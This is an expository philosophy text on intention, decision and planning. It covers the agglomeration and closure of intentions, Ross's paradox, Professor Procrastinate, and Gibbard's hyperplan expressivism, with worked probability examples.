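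Bratman applies the consistency condition to a case in which someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand. In each game, the player guides a missile towards a target that is hard to hit. The player knows that the games are linked and will shut down if both targets are about to be hit, so nobody can hit both. Hitting either target earns a reward.

Playing both games can be sensible. Suppose the player has an independent 0.3 chance of being on course to hit each target. Playing both games then raises the probability of winning from 0.3 with one game to 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, despite a 0.09 chance of shutting down the machines.

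Now suppose that the player hits target 1 through skill, in just the way they were trying to. They seem to have hit it intentionally. If doing something intentionally always required intending to do it, the player would have intended to hit target 1 and, by symmetry, target 2. But the player knows that these intentions can't both succeed, so having both would be irrational. Since the player is not irrational, Bratman concludes that they intended to hit neither target, and perhaps intended only to try to hit each.

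One could object that the reward gives the player a good reason to have both intentions, even if they conflict. Bratman replies that pursuing the reward requires only trying to hit each target. One could also object that the player intentionally hit one or the other of the two targets, not target 1 in particular. Bratman answers that target 1 separately guided the player's attempt to hit it, and that this attempt ended when the player saw that target 1 had been hit.

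Goldstein (2016), in *A Preface Paradox for Intention*, rejects agglomeration using cases with many more intentions. In one case, Susan wants to visit 20 cathedrals on a trip to Europe but can afford tickets for only 19. She plans every visit in detail anyway, because she is sure a strike or a special event will prevent one of them. She intends each visit, but she also intends to skip at least one cathedral. Agglomeration would require her to intend all 20 visits together, which contradicts her intention to skip at least one.

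Goldstein concludes that intentions come in degrees that obey the laws of probability, and that someone intends an action when the degree is high enough. Suppose there are 20 cathedrals, and Susan's degrees are spread evenly over the 20 ways of skipping exactly one. She then intends each visit to degree 19/20 = 0.95 but all 20 together to degree 0. Goldstein grants that Bratman's player may not intend to hit either target, but finds it less plausible that Susan intends none of her visits and is only going to try.

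A defender of agglomeration can also reply that Susan may intend to visit each cathedral if it is open and she still has the money. Bratman counts a conditional intention as realised when its condition is not met, so she could realise all 20 of these intentions. If every cathedral turned out to be open, she would skip the last one, which also fits this description. This reply makes many ordinary intentions conditional, which is a drawback. But it preserves the idea that a person's intentions form a plan, whereas Goldstein's degrees make it harder to say what Susan's plan is.

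Goldstein later viewed agglomeration more favourably. Beddor and Goldstein, in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, count it as a merit of their theory that it implies the principle, though they acknowledge the earlier objection. They point out that it sounds incoherent to say that Ana intends to ski at Zermatt this winter and intends to ski at Chamonix this winter, but doesn't intend to ski at both.

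### Consequence

Suppose a patient intends to have a tooth drilled and is certain that it will hurt. The patient does not seem to intend the pain. Peet, in *Contrastive Intentions*, lists marks of intention taken from Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. People look for means to what they intend, reject options incompatible with it, and try to bring it about. The patient does not look for ways to make sure the drilling hurts, and would gladly accept an anaesthetic. So intentions are not closed under foreseen consequence.

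But the patient must intend some things that follow from having the tooth drilled. If the patient knows that the only way to get treatment is to book an appointment, it would be irrational to intend the treatment without intending to book. So a closure principle for intentions has to include necessary means and leave out side effects.

Beddor and Goldstein's theory does this by making intention relative to a question about what to do. They represent the question as a set of mutually exclusive courses of action that the agent is deliberating about. An agent intends *p* when two conditions hold:

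- *p* is true in every possible world that fits the agent's intentions;
- *p* is equivalent to one of the courses of action or to a disjunction of several.

The patient is choosing among four courses: book and have treatment, book without having treatment, have treatment without booking, and do neither. "I book" is equivalent to the disjunction of the two courses that include booking, so the patient can intend it. The patient feels pain in every world that fits the plan, but no disjunction of the courses is equivalent to feeling pain, so the patient does not intend the pain. Beddor and Goldstein add that anyone who seriously considers an end must also consider the means they believe necessary, because ignoring those means makes success unlikely, while ignoring a side effect does not.

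A patient who thinks hard about the pain before agreeing to the treatment is a more difficult case, because the pain then seems to be part of what the patient is deliberating about. Beddor and Goldstein suggest that the question the agent faces should include only acts that the agent believes will help to cause what they want, all things considered. The drilling meets this condition, but the pain is only an effect of the drilling. This gives the right answer, but it builds the distinction between means and side effects into the question, so it can't explain that distinction.

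The theory restricts closure under logical consequence in the same way. If an agent intends *p*, and *p* entails *q*, the theory requires the agent to intend *q* only when the agent is deliberating about *q*. For example, the police may intend to arrest whoever committed the murder, which entails that there was a murder. But they do not intend there to have been one, because they can't deliberate about whether a past murder happened. This resembles the restricted norm for preferences, which requires an agent to derive a preference only when the agent cares about the comparison.

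### The problem of the package deal

Philosophers often illustrate the difference between intending and foreseeing with two bombers. Terror Bomber drops a bomb to kill civilians and so weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber drops the same bomb to destroy a munitions factory, and foresees with regret that it will kill the same civilians. Strategic Bomber seems not to intend their deaths. Bratman's "problem of the package deal" is that this conflicts with two plausible claims about decisions, which Rozeboom states separately:

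1. If a rational agent takes an important side effect into account and decides to act anyway, the decision includes the side effect.
2. A rational agent intends whatever it decides to do.

If Strategic Bomber thought about the deaths before deciding, these claims together imply that a rational Strategic Bomber intends them.

Rozeboom defends the claim about including side effects with the case of a father who can't both pick up his child from school and get to a job interview. He chooses the interview, but is so uncomfortable with the choice that he treats leaving the child at school as something he merely predicts. Rozeboom argues that the father has not fully settled what to do, because he has not accepted the main drawback of going to the interview. Gilbert Harman rejected the claim, arguing that decisions should be simple because keeping track of side effects through beliefs saves mental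 effort. But the father already believes his child will be left at school, and this belief does not settle the matter for him.

Bratman accepts that decisions include foreseen side effects but denies that people intend everything they decide on. On this view, Strategic Bomber chooses a whole scenario, including the deaths, but does not intend the deaths because of a personal policy against killing civilians. Rozeboom objects that people can foresee a side effect without intending it even if they have no such policy. For instance, the dental patient can foresee pain without intending it and needs no policy against pain to do so.

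Rozeboom proposes instead that someone considering an action already has a qualified intention to do it for the sake of some end if they decide to do it. Considering a side effect brings it into the decision but does not make it part of that end.

Peet keeps both claims by changing the structure of intention. Suppose a billionaire pays Ben to fill a house with poisonous gas, and Ben discovers a family inside but reluctantly continues. Peet says Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but does not intend to kill them rather than let them live. Such an intention compares two alternatives, as a preference does, but also commits Ben to one over the other. The proposal explains why Ben would save the family if he could still be paid. It also requires giving up the ordinary idea that people simply intend to do things.

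In *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, Di Nucci doubts that the story of the two bombers describes their beliefs fully enough. If both have the same beliefs about what the bombs will cause, it is unclear why Terror Bomber sets out to kill anyone. This matters for the moral comparison between them, but the case against closure requires only one person who foresees an effect without intending it, such as the dental patient.

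If Bratman and Rozeboom are right, decisions and intentions have different closure properties. A rational decision includes the important consequences that the agent considered, whereas the intention it produces only has to include the end and the means.

### Disjunction

Someone who decides to post a letter does not seem to have decided to post it or burn it, even though posting it guarantees that they post it or burn it. The philosopher Alf Ross raised this problem in 1941 for statements about what people must do. Lindström (2007), in *Ross' paradox*, traces it to a standard principle of deontic logic, the logic of obligation: if someone ought to do *a*, and doing *a* necessarily involves doing *b*, they ought to do *b*. By this principle, anyone who ought to post a letter ought to post it or burn it.

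A stronger version adds a second principle, which Persson also sets out in *Alf Ross' paradox*: if you ought to do *a* or *b*, and you do not do *a*, then you ought to do *b*. Suppose you promised to post a letter. You ought to post it or burn it, so if you do not post it, you ought to burn it.

The added principle makes sense when the obligation leaves a real choice. If you owe a friend either money or a day's work and you don't pay, you should do the work. The obligation to post or burn the letter leaves no such choice, because it was derived from the obligation to post the letter, and burning it doesn't meet that original obligation.

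Decisions differ in the same way. Someone who has decided to post a letter or burn it wants to be rid of it and has not settled how. If the postbox is sealed, they should burn the letter, whereas someone who has decided to post it should look for another postbox. These are different states of mind, and deciding to post the letter does not include deciding to post it or burn it.

Beddor and Goldstein's theory nevertheless implies that someone who intends to post the letter also intends to post it or burn it, provided that burning it is among the acts they are considering. Beddor and Goldstein can defend this by treating the disjunctive intention as only a description of what the person's plan guarantees. On that reading the inference is harmless, but the disjunctive intention gives no guidance about what to do if posting fails. Preferences do not raise this problem, since Jeffrey's agent can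 rank "I post it or burn it" below "I post it". Gibbard, who starts from permitting and forbidding particular acts, has to explain what a disjunctive decision is.

### Professor Procrastinate

The principle behind Ross's paradox also leads from a whole course of action to its parts. Accepting an invitation and then writing a review necessarily involves accepting the invitation. In 1986, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a case in which this inference seems to fail. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate, the best-qualified reviewer, to review a book. The professor could accept and write the review, but after accepting would probably put it off for ever. Suppose the possible courses have these values:

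| Course of action | Value |
|---|---|
| Accept and write | 10 |
| Decline | 5 |
| Accept and not write | 0 |

If the chance of writing after accepting is 0.1, accepting has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, which is less than the 5 for declining. The best full course of action, accepting and then writing, therefore begins with a step that is worse than declining. Accepting would be better only if the chance of writing were above 0.5.

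Possibilists hold that the professor ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action the professor can carry out, and that being likely to procrastinate is no excuse. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, hold that the professor ought to decline, because whether the professor ought to accept depends on what would happen afterwards. Possibilism preserves the inference from the whole to its parts, but following its advice would leave the editor with an expected value of 1 instead of 5. Actualism gives better advice about the next step, but seems to excuse the professor because of a fault the professor could overcome.

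Actualists may also say that the professor ought to accept and write, since that is the best course. They then have to deny that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Hedden (2012) reports in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* that Jackson and Pargetter argue the professor can still do everything required, because if the professor did accept and write, it would no longer be true that the professor ought to have declined. Hedden replies that this works only if what people ought to do depends on what they will actually do. If it depends on what they believe, a professor who expects to procrastinate has two requirements that cannot both be met.

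Intentions differ from obligations here. Beddor and Goldstein observe that a rational professor who intends to accept and write also intends to accept. So the case shows that the best course of action may have a part that is not worth choosing by itself, not that someone can decide to do two things without deciding to do each.

*Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning* (2020) similarly distinguishes taking a step for the sake of an end from taking the same step as a self-contained option. On this account, people have reason to take means to a worthwhile end only for the sake of that end. The professor may have a reason to accept in order to write, but this gives no reason to accept without intending to write.

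### What counts as an option

Hedden traces the conflict in the professor's case to the way we divide up the options. If the options are just accepting and declining, declining is best. But if accepting is split by whether the professor then writes, the best option is to accept and write. A theory that allows both divisions can have contradictory implications about what to do.

Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis took options to be things the agent is able to do. Hedden objects with the case of Jane, a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She is able to cross it, and crossing would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. It would be strange to call her irrational for turning back. If options are instead what an agent believes it can do, Jane may be required to cross a creek that she wrongly thinks she can cross. Limiting options to what the agent knows it can do would give two hikers with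 the same beliefs and desires different options if one of them is mistaken about the creek.

Hedden concludes that an agent's options are the decisions it can make at a given moment. Jane can decide to try to cross even if she might fail, and which decisions she can make depends on her beliefs and desires. The value of an option then includes what would happen if she made the decision and failed to carry it out.

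The professor can decide to decline, or decide to accept and leave the writing for later. If Bratman is right that people can't decide to do what they believe they won't do, a professor convinced the review will never appear can't decide to accept and write it. Even if that decision is possible, it is worth only 1 if the chance of writing stays at 0.1. But if deciding to write would raise the chance to 0.6, the decision would be worth 6, and the professor should make it.

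This may seem too lenient, but Hedden answers that the professor may still be open to criticism for being weak-willed, or for believing without good evidence that the review would never get written, though not for deciding to decline.

Hedden's options are not closed under conjunction or disjunction. "Deciding to accept" here means deciding only to accept, so an agent cannot both make that decision and decide to accept and write, even though accepting and writing involves accepting.

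### Wedgwood's argument against preferences as choices

If decisions and preferences are so different, defining preferences in terms of choices may seem a mistake. Wedgwood argues against the view that preferring *A* to *B* is a conditional choice to take *A* and not *B* if one takes either. He argues that preferences defined this way need not satisfy the axioms of expected utility. He sets aside mere dispositions to choose, because he thinks they are subject to weaker rational requirements than actual attitudes.

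An obvious problem is that people sometimes choose arbitrarily between options they consider equally good. Wedgwood solves it by dividing choice into two stages. The agent first identifies the eligible options and then, if there are several, picks one arbitrarily. Preferring *A* to *B* is then a conditional choice to count *A* as eligible and *B* as not, if either is eligible.

The main argument uses an example from John Broome. Let *A* be a career in the army and *B* a career in the church. Suppose neither is better than the other, and they are not equally good. Let *A*⁺ be the same army career with a salary $500 higher.

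1. If only *A* and *B* are available, a rational agent counts both as eligible, so it has no preference between them.
2. If *A*⁺ is available too, the agent counts *A*⁺ and *B* as eligible but rejects *A*, so it prefers *B* to *A*.
3. A utility function gives each option a value that does not depend on what else is available.
4. So neither one utility function nor a set of them can represent these preferences.

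A defender of expected utility could treat *A* as a different option when *A*⁺ is also available. Wedgwood replies that this would make it impossible for the same outcomes to appear in many different lotteries, as the representation theorems require.

A better reply rejects step 2. The agent rejects *A* because *A*⁺ is better, and this implies nothing about how *A* compares with *B*. Suppose two utility functions represent the agent's preferences:

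| | *A* | *A*⁺ | *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*₁ | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| *u*₂ | 5 | 6 | 8 |

An option is eligible if at least one function ranks it highest. When only *A* and *B* are available, both are eligible, because *u*₁ ranks *A* highest and *u*₂ ranks *B* highest. When *A*⁺ is added, *u*₁ ranks *A*⁺ highest and *u*₂ still ranks *B* highest, so *A* is no longer eligible. The same two functions explain both choices, and the agent never prefers *B* to *A*, because the functions rank them in opposite orders.

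Wedgwood himself describes this rule when he discusses incomplete preferences. Someone who wants to define preferences by choices can adopt it by considering only what the agent would choose between two options when no others are available. By that test, the agent prefers *A*⁺ to *A* and has no other preferences among the three, which is consistent with transitivity. The test does not distinguish a gap from indifference, and doing so still requires a small improvement such as *A*⁺.

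## How does Gibbard get logically complex judgments from simple decisions?

Allan Gibbard's account of normative judgment starts from decisions about particular acts, such as forbidding oneself to leave. It explains judgments containing "or", "not" or "if" by the combinations of beliefs and decisions those judgments rule out.

The account is a form of expressivism. Expressivists explain a word like "must" by describing the state of mind of someone who uses it, instead of looking for a property of acts that the word stands for. On a simple version of the view, Holmes expresses a decision to pack when he says "I must pack". The Frege–Geach problem, which Peter Geach posed in 1965, is that people also use such words in sentences that express no decision. Consider this argument:

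1. Either the train has gone or I must pack.
2. The train has not gone.
3. So I must pack.

Holmes can accept the first premise without having decided to pack. But if "I must pack" expresses a decision in the conclusion and something else in the premise, the argument seems to equivocate, although it is plainly valid. In *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, Schroeter and Schroeter identify consistency in planning as the key to Gibbard's answer. Someone who decides to court a woman is committed to not intending anything inconsistent with courting her. Gibbard uses this kind of consistency to build a logic of plans that mirrors the logic of belief.

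### Hyperplans

In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard imagines a hyperplan, which covers every occasion for choice that anyone could conceivably face and either permits or forbids each alternative. Formally, a situation *s* consists of a possible world, an agent in that world, and a time at which the agent has a choice. The set *a*(*s*) contains the alternatives in *s*, which are maximally specific acts. A hyperplan *p* assigns to each situation a non-empty subset *p*(*s*) of *a*(*s*), which contains the acts it permits there. It can permit several acts in one situation, but it never forbids all of them.

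A hyperplan covers Watson's choices as well as Holmes's, since people make judgments about one another. But Ayars (2022) notes that there seems to be no such thing as deciding for another person. On Gibbard's account, if Holmes thinks that Watson must pack, Holmes requires packing of himself for the hypothetical case of being in Watson's exact situation.

That situation includes Watson's tastes and evidence. Gibbard can't stand asparagus, but he plans to love it for the case of being his wife, who loves it. He plans to abhor torture even for the case of being someone who delights in it, and he takes this to show that he doesn't regard torture as a matter of taste. Plans in this broad sense also cover beliefs. When Gibbard (2009) says in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* that our evidence warrants belief in natural selection but Hume's did not, he expresses a plan to believe in it given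 our evidence but not given Hume's.

### Pairs of worlds and hyperplans

A hyperplan can permit different acts in different situations, and Holmes may not know which situation he is in. Gibbard therefore represents a state of mind by the set of pairs it leaves open, where each pair consists of a possible world and a hyperplan. Each world has a marked person and time, so it also settles who one is and what time it is. A factual belief excludes pairs because of their worlds, a plan excludes them because of their hyperplans, and other judgments exclude them because of the combination of world and hyperplan.

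Suppose Holmes is about to look at the clock. He will learn either that he can still catch the train or that it has gone, and will then either pack or stay put. In each of these two situations, a hyperplan permits only packing, only staying, or both. If we ignore all other situations, there are 3 × 3 = 9 hyperplans. Each can be paired with either world, which makes 18 pairs.

- "The train has gone" holds in the 9 pairs whose world is one where it has gone.
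- "I must pack" holds in a pair if the hyperplan permits only packing in the situation that Holmes faces in that world. Three hyperplans do so for each world, so the judgment holds in 6 pairs.
- "Either the train has gone or I must pack" holds in every pair where at least one of these two judgments holds. There are 9 pairs in which the train has gone, and 3 more in which it has not gone but Holmes must pack, so the total is 12.

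If Holmes accepts the disjunction and then learns that the train has not gone, he is left with those last 3 pairs. "I must pack" holds in all of them, so the argument is valid. The words "I must pack" contribute the same 6 pairs to the premise and to the conclusion, so they mean the same thing in both. But Holmes can accept the premise without deciding to pack, since if he is sure that the train has gone, he can accept it whatever his plans are.

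This disjunction excludes some combinations of worlds and hyperplans but leaves every world and every hyperplan open, so it can't be split into a belief and a separate plan. The philosopher Seth Yalcin suggested to Gibbard that a set of worlds and a separate set of hyperplans would be enough to explain Holmes's judgment that he must pack now. Yalcin also suggested that hyperplans could specify what is permitted given an agent's information instead of the agent's actual situation. In *Reply to Commentators*, Gibbard accepts both suggestions but adds that Watson's judgments about Holmes still need pairs of worlds and hyperplans, since Watson may not know what information Holmes has.

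### Commitment

Gibbard calls an imaginary state of mind that leaves just one pair open a hyperstate. Someone in a hyperstate has a belief about every question of fact and a plan for every contingency, which no real person has. In *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, Morton sets out the principle that connects hyperstates with ordinary thinkers. A person is committed to a claim if they would accept it in every hyperstate they could reach without changing their mind. They may add beliefs and plans, but they may not come to accept anything they now deny.

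Morton compares the principle to a result in logic: a sentence follows from some premises exactly when every complete and consistent set of sentences that includes the premises also includes the sentence. Reflexive and transitive preferences are related to their complete extensions in the same way. (Morton also doubts that a real thinker could be in some of these completed states.)

A state of mind is then consistent if it can be extended to at least one hyperstate. In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2006) accordingly explains the fault in an inconsistent set of plans as a conflict between every complete contingency plan and something in the set. Someone who plans to be in Berkeley today and on top of Mount Kenya today will also fail to carry out at least one of the plans. But Gibbard's explanation is more general, since it also covers plans that people will never have a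 chance to carry out, such as a plan for what to prefer if one were Brutus on the Ides of March.

As with preferences, commitment is weaker than attitude closure: Holmes may accept both premises about the train without having drawn the conclusion yet.

The principle of commitment also makes requirements agglomerate. If every act a hyperplan permits includes shopping, and every one includes meeting a friend, then every one includes both. So anyone who requires themselves to do each is committed to requiring themselves to do both, whether or not intentions agglomerate.

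### Two acts and eight states of mind

A case with one situation and two acts, *a* and *b*, shows how far simple decisions go by themselves. A hyperplan permits only *a*, only *b*, or both. A state of mind leaves some of these three hyperplans open and excludes the rest, so there are 2³ = 8 possible states. Simple decisions exclude hyperplans as follows:

- permitting *a* excludes "only *b*";
- forbidding *a* excludes "only *a*" and "both";
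- requiring *a* excludes "only *b*" and "both".

The same goes for *b*. Forbidding *b* has the same effect as requiring *a*, because a hyperplan must permit something. An agent who makes several decisions excludes everything that any one of those decisions excludes.

| Decisions | Only *a* | Only *b* | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | open | open | open |
| Permit *a* | open | – | open |
| Permit *b* | – | open | open |
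| Permit *a* and permit *b* | – | – | open |
| Forbid *b*, or require *a* | open | – | – |
| Forbid *a*, or require *b* | – | open | – |
| Permit *a* and forbid *a* | – | – | – |
| No combination | open | open | – |

Combinations of decisions therefore produce seven of the eight states. The last row describes someone who thinks exactly one of the acts is permissible but has not settled which.

People can be in this state. In Gibbard's lectures, a father stands on a river bank after two canoes have capsized. He can rescue his own daughter from the far canoe or two strangers' children who are nearer to him, but he can't do both. Suppose he is sure that one rescue is right and the other wrong, but he doesn't know which. He has not permitted, forbidden or required either rescue. But if he now permits himself to rescue his daughter, his state commits him to forbidding himself the other rescue.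 A father with no view could permit himself to rescue his daughter and remain undecided about the other children.

Simple decisions are enough for some logical operations but not others. The negation of permitting *a* is forbidding *a*, which is itself a simple decision. An agent gets a conjunction by making both decisions. But no decision or combination of decisions amounts to the missing state, the disjunction "*a* is forbidden or *b* is forbidden". This disjunction is also the negation of "both are permissible", so negating a conjunction causes the same difficulty.

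With more acts, the judgments soon far outnumber the combinations of decisions. Three acts allow 7 hyperplans and so 2⁷ = 128 states, but combinations of decisions produce only 24 of them. Four acts allow 32,768 states, of which decisions produce 77. In general, decisions about *n* acts produce 3ⁿ − *n* states. The agent can permit each act, forbid it or leave it undecided, which gives 3ⁿ combinations. We subtract *n* because an agent who forbids all acts but one has in effect permitted the last, so permitting it and leaving it undecided give the same state.

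The sets also distinguish different disjunctive judgments. Suppose someone can post a letter, burn it or keep it.

- "I must post it or burn it" forbids keeping the letter. It leaves open the hyperplans that permit only posting, only burning, or both of these, and a single decision produces this state.
- "Either I must post it or I must burn it" leaves open only the first two of these hyperplans. No combination of decisions produces this state.
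- "I may post it or burn it, but I may not keep it" leaves open only the hyperplan that permits both posting and burning.

Someone who judges "I must post the letter" leaves open only the hyperplan that permits posting and nothing else. They are therefore also committed to "I must post it or burn it", so Ross's inference from the first judgment to the second is valid on Gibbard's account. But they are not committed to permitting themselves to burn the letter. The inference may sound wrong because people hear "post it or burn it" as offering a choice, which would permit burning.

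Decisions are therefore few, and each concerns a single act, with no "or" or "if" in it. Judgments are closed as a type of attitude, because every set of pairs has a complement and any two sets have an intersection and a union. The domain need not be closed, since "*a* or *b*" need not be a further act. An agent also need not hold every judgment that exists. In the same way, the diner's attitudes were closed even though the menu of three dishes was not.

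Gibbard describes the more complex judgments as restrictions. In his 2009 talk, he says that normative beliefs are states of planning or restrictions on planning, and that there can be restrictions on restrictions. The father's state is a restriction because he has ruled out being indifferent between the rescues but hasn't settled on either.

### Permitting, forbidding and requiring

Gibbard's lectures divide thinking about what to do into two stages. People first form preferences among the alternatives, and if several are tied for most preferred, they then pick one of those. Normative judgment belongs to the first stage. To believe that an act is okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it. A person ought to do an act when it is okay to do it and not okay not to.

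In *Reply to Commentators* (2022), Gibbard gives up the word "plan" because his special sense of it needed constant disclaimers. He now explains normative words directly through what people permit, forbid and require of themselves. To believe that one must do something is to require it of oneself, to believe that an act is permissible is to permit it to oneself, and to believe that one must not do it is to forbid it to oneself. ("Ought" means the same as "must" here.)

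These explanations would be empty if permitting oneself an act were just believing it permissible. Gibbard draws a comparison with A. J. Ayer's view that to believe something good is to favour it. Ayer's view has content because we can describe favouring independently, by its tendency to make people promote what they favour. Gibbard similarly describes permitting, forbidding and requiring by their role in the process that leads to action. An agent who has resolved every uncertainty permits itself at least one alternative and forbids itself the rest. It then does what it permits, picking one alternative if it permits several. People can also do something they permit themselves before they have settled what else to permit.

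In 2003, Gibbard tied requiring an act closely to doing it. He held that people who accept with every part of their mind that they must defy a bully right now will do so if they can, and that if they don't, some part of them did not accept it. T. M. Scanlon's counterexample is a man who is convinced that he must call his doctor for news about a possible cancer, but dreads the answer and doesn't call. Gibbard thinks the man's thought is probably "I must call, but not quite yet". He also says he has lately retreated to a weaker view, though he isn't sure he needs to. On this view, people can believe that they must act now and fail to do so, but they are then inconsistent. The weaker view is enough for the logic, which depends only on which states conflict with each other.

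### Choosing and picking

Yalcin raised a different problem for identifying normative judgment with planning. A man about to walk to a couch decides to start with his left foot. He doesn't think he ought to start with the left, since the right would do just as well. His decision is more specific than his view about what he ought to do, so a single set of pairs can't represent both.

Gibbard replies that his account concerns choosing, not picking. People pick when they consider more than one alternative eligible and take one of them. The standard example is Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. An ass that can pick permits itself both bales and eats, say, the left one. It has not forbidden itself the right one, and it does not disagree with an equally indifferent ass that eats the right one. In the two-act example, its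 state leaves open only the hyperplan that permits both acts, and picking does not change this. An ass that required itself to eat the left bale would also eat it, but would be in a different state.

Gibbard's simple decisions are therefore narrower than the decisions Bratman discusses, which include settling in advance on one of several equally attractive options, something Gibbard counts only as picking. His reply answers Yalcin's objection but leaves the resulting intention out of his account, so a full description of the man on his way to the couch would need a second state for what he has settled on doing.

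The reply also leaves preferential gaps in an unclear position. Gibbard describes people who permit themselves several acts as indifferent among them. But Sartre's young man might permit himself both to stay with his mother and to leave, without being indifferent. Suppose a slightly better way of staying becomes available. A hyperplan can treat three different situations as follows:

| Available acts | Permitted acts |
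|---|---|
| Stay, leave | Both |
| Better way of staying, leave | Both |
| Stay, better way of staying | Better way of staying |

By the small-improvement test, this pattern indicates a gap in preferences. The definition of a hyperplan allows the pattern because it does not restrict how the acts permitted in one situation relate to those permitted in another. A hyperplan is complete in that it settles which acts are permissible in every situation, but the preferences behind it may still be incomplete. Only a further requirement on plans could rule out such incomplete preferences.

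### Which claims are true or false

The construction works for claims that hold or fail in each pair taken by itself, and Gibbard limits truth and falsity in the full sense to much the same claims. For him, to call a claim true is mostly to agree with it, but a claim is fully true or false only if a maximally specific way for things to be would settle it, so that an observer with an opinion about everything would either agree or disagree with it.

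Normative claims pass this test. Someone who has decided what to do in every possible situation will have a view on whether people must give weight to the interests of others. A fully decided egoist could say no and be as coherent as someone who says yes, and logic doesn't determine which of them is right. Gibbard treats this as a question about how to live, and people can disagree about it even when they agree on all the natural facts. He therefore calls normative claims true or false, but no longer calls them factual.

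"The keys might be on the shelf" does not pass. A speaker can properly say it when the keys are in a drawer, but an observer who knew this would not accept it. The speaker's state leaves open at least one pair in which the keys are on the shelf, which is a feature of the whole set of pairs rather than of any single pair. The principle of commitment also gives odd results for such claims. The speaker could reach a hyperstate in which the keys are in the drawer without changing their mind about anything, and they would then reject the claim. The principle therefore implies that they are not committed to a claim they accept.

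Gibbard says the same about some conditionals. In his best-known example, Sly Pete folds in a poker game. One observer knows that Pete knew his opponent's hand, and so would have called only with a winning hand. This observer can properly say "If Pete called, he won". Another knows that Pete had the weaker hand, and can properly say "If Pete called, he didn't win". An observer who knows everything knows that Pete did not call, and has no view about whether he won if he did. Such conditionals follow some logical rules, but they do not behave in every way like claims that are true or false.

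### What coherence theorems show about plans

Gibbard thinks decision theory systematically develops intuitions about what to do and why. In his lectures, he concludes from the theorems of Savage and his forerunner Frank Ramsey that Jeremy Bentham, who thought people should maximise pleasure, was right at least formally, in that a consistent person advances the good on some scale, though the scale need not measure pleasure.

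In 2022, Gibbard states the result for full contingency plans. Any such plan for responding to new information that meets all the requirements of coherence amounts to an instruction to maximise expected utility. This formulation helps because the theorems require a large domain of choices, and the completed plan contains those choices even though the person may have made only a few decisions. Each coherent way of completing those decisions has its own utilities and probabilities, and the person is committed only to what all the completions share. Aumann's sets of utility functions have the same structure.

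The theorems don't help anyone decide which completion to adopt. Gibbard makes this point about people who don't know which moral theory is correct. To apply decision theory to their uncertainty, they would already need answers to the questions that trouble them. He also expects that most people's actual aims and beliefs are incoherent, so he applies the theory to the aims and degrees of belief that it makes sense to have.

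Gibbard illustrates the conflict between expected utility theory and intuition with a problem from the economist Richard Zeckhauser. Someone forces you to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, and you can pay to remove one bullet. Most people would pay less to remove one of four bullets than to remove the only bullet, but the theory implies that you should pay more.

Let *u*(*w*) be the utility of surviving with wealth *w*, and let death have a utility of 0 however much money you leave. If *x* is the most you would pay to remove a single bullet, then

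*u*(*w* − *x*) = ⅚ *u*(*w*),

because paying makes survival certain and not paying gives you a chance of five in six. With four bullets, removing one raises the chance of survival from two in six to three in six. If *y* is the most you would pay, then ½ *u*(*w* − *y*) = ⅓ *u*(*w*), and so

*u*(*w* − *y*) = ⅔ *u*(*w*).

Since ⅔ is less than ⅚, *y* is greater than *x*. For example, if you have $600,000 and the utility of survival is proportional to the money you have left, you should pay up to $100,000 to remove the only bullet, but up to $200,000 to remove one of four.

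Gibbard argues for this answer without starting from expected utility. He replaces the four-bullet game with a game in two stages. You first play with three bullets and cannot buy your way out. If you survive, you play again with two bullets unless you pay to remove both. If you don't pay, your chance of surviving both stages is ½ × ⅔ = ⅓, the same as with four bullets. If you do pay, it is ½, the same as with three. So you should pay as much to remove one bullet of four as to remove both bullets of two, which is surely more than you would pay to remove the only bullet in a gun.

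The argument relies on several strong intuitions. Emptying the revolver is worth more when it holds two bullets than when it holds one. Your chance of survival and how much money you will have if you live are almost all that matters in these choices. It also makes no difference whether you choose what to pay before the first stage or after surviving it. Anyone who would pay less in the four-bullet game must reject at least one of these intuitions. Gibbard believes departing from the orthodox theory loses more intuitive support than it gains, but he admits that he has not given the full argument and that experts disagree about whether it can succeed.

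One of these intuitions is a complex judgment. If you plan to pay more to empty the revolver when it holds two bullets than when it holds one, you exclude only the hyperplans on which you pay at least as much for one bullet as for two. You have not decided how much to pay in either case.

It is less clear that someone who would pay less in the four-bullet game has inconsistent plans. Plans are inconsistent when no hyperplan, or complete contingency plan, fits them all. But by this definition, some hyperplans permit paying a large sum to remove the only bullet and forbid paying more than a small sum to remove one of four. The person's plans are therefore inconsistent only if the axioms of decision theory rule out such hyperplans as complete plans for living. Gibbard calls it a tricky question whether the axioms are strictly matters of consistency, so he prefers the word "coherence".

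## Does Gibbard's account explain the logic or assume it?

Gibbard's logic rests on two claims about states of mind that the hyperplan construction does not prove. One is that permitting an act conflicts with forbidding it. Gibbard defines hyperplans so that none does both, but a definition can't show that a person who did both would be making a mistake. The other is that people are committed to whatever every way of completing their plans would include. Critics have attacked both claims, and some doubt that all the states of mind the construction describes exist.

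Philosophers usually explain conflict between ordinary beliefs by their content. Believing that the train has gone conflicts with believing that it hasn't, because the two beliefs can't both be true. Gibbard instead treats disagreement as basic and explains accepting a negation as disagreeing with the original claim. In a passage of *Thinking How to Live* that Yalcin quotes, he grants that this may look like theft, but replies that his opponents help themselves to an unexplained notion of truth: "It's a thieving world, and I'm no worse than the others."

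### Indifference and indecision

Someone indifferent between two acts, *a* and *b*, leaves open only hyperplans that permit both, while someone undecided also leaves open hyperplans that permit only one. The philosopher James Dreier asked what makes one of these descriptions true of a person rather than the other. A realist can answer that the indifferent person believes the acts are equally good and the undecided person has no such belief. An expressivist must explain the difference without appealing to beliefs about value.

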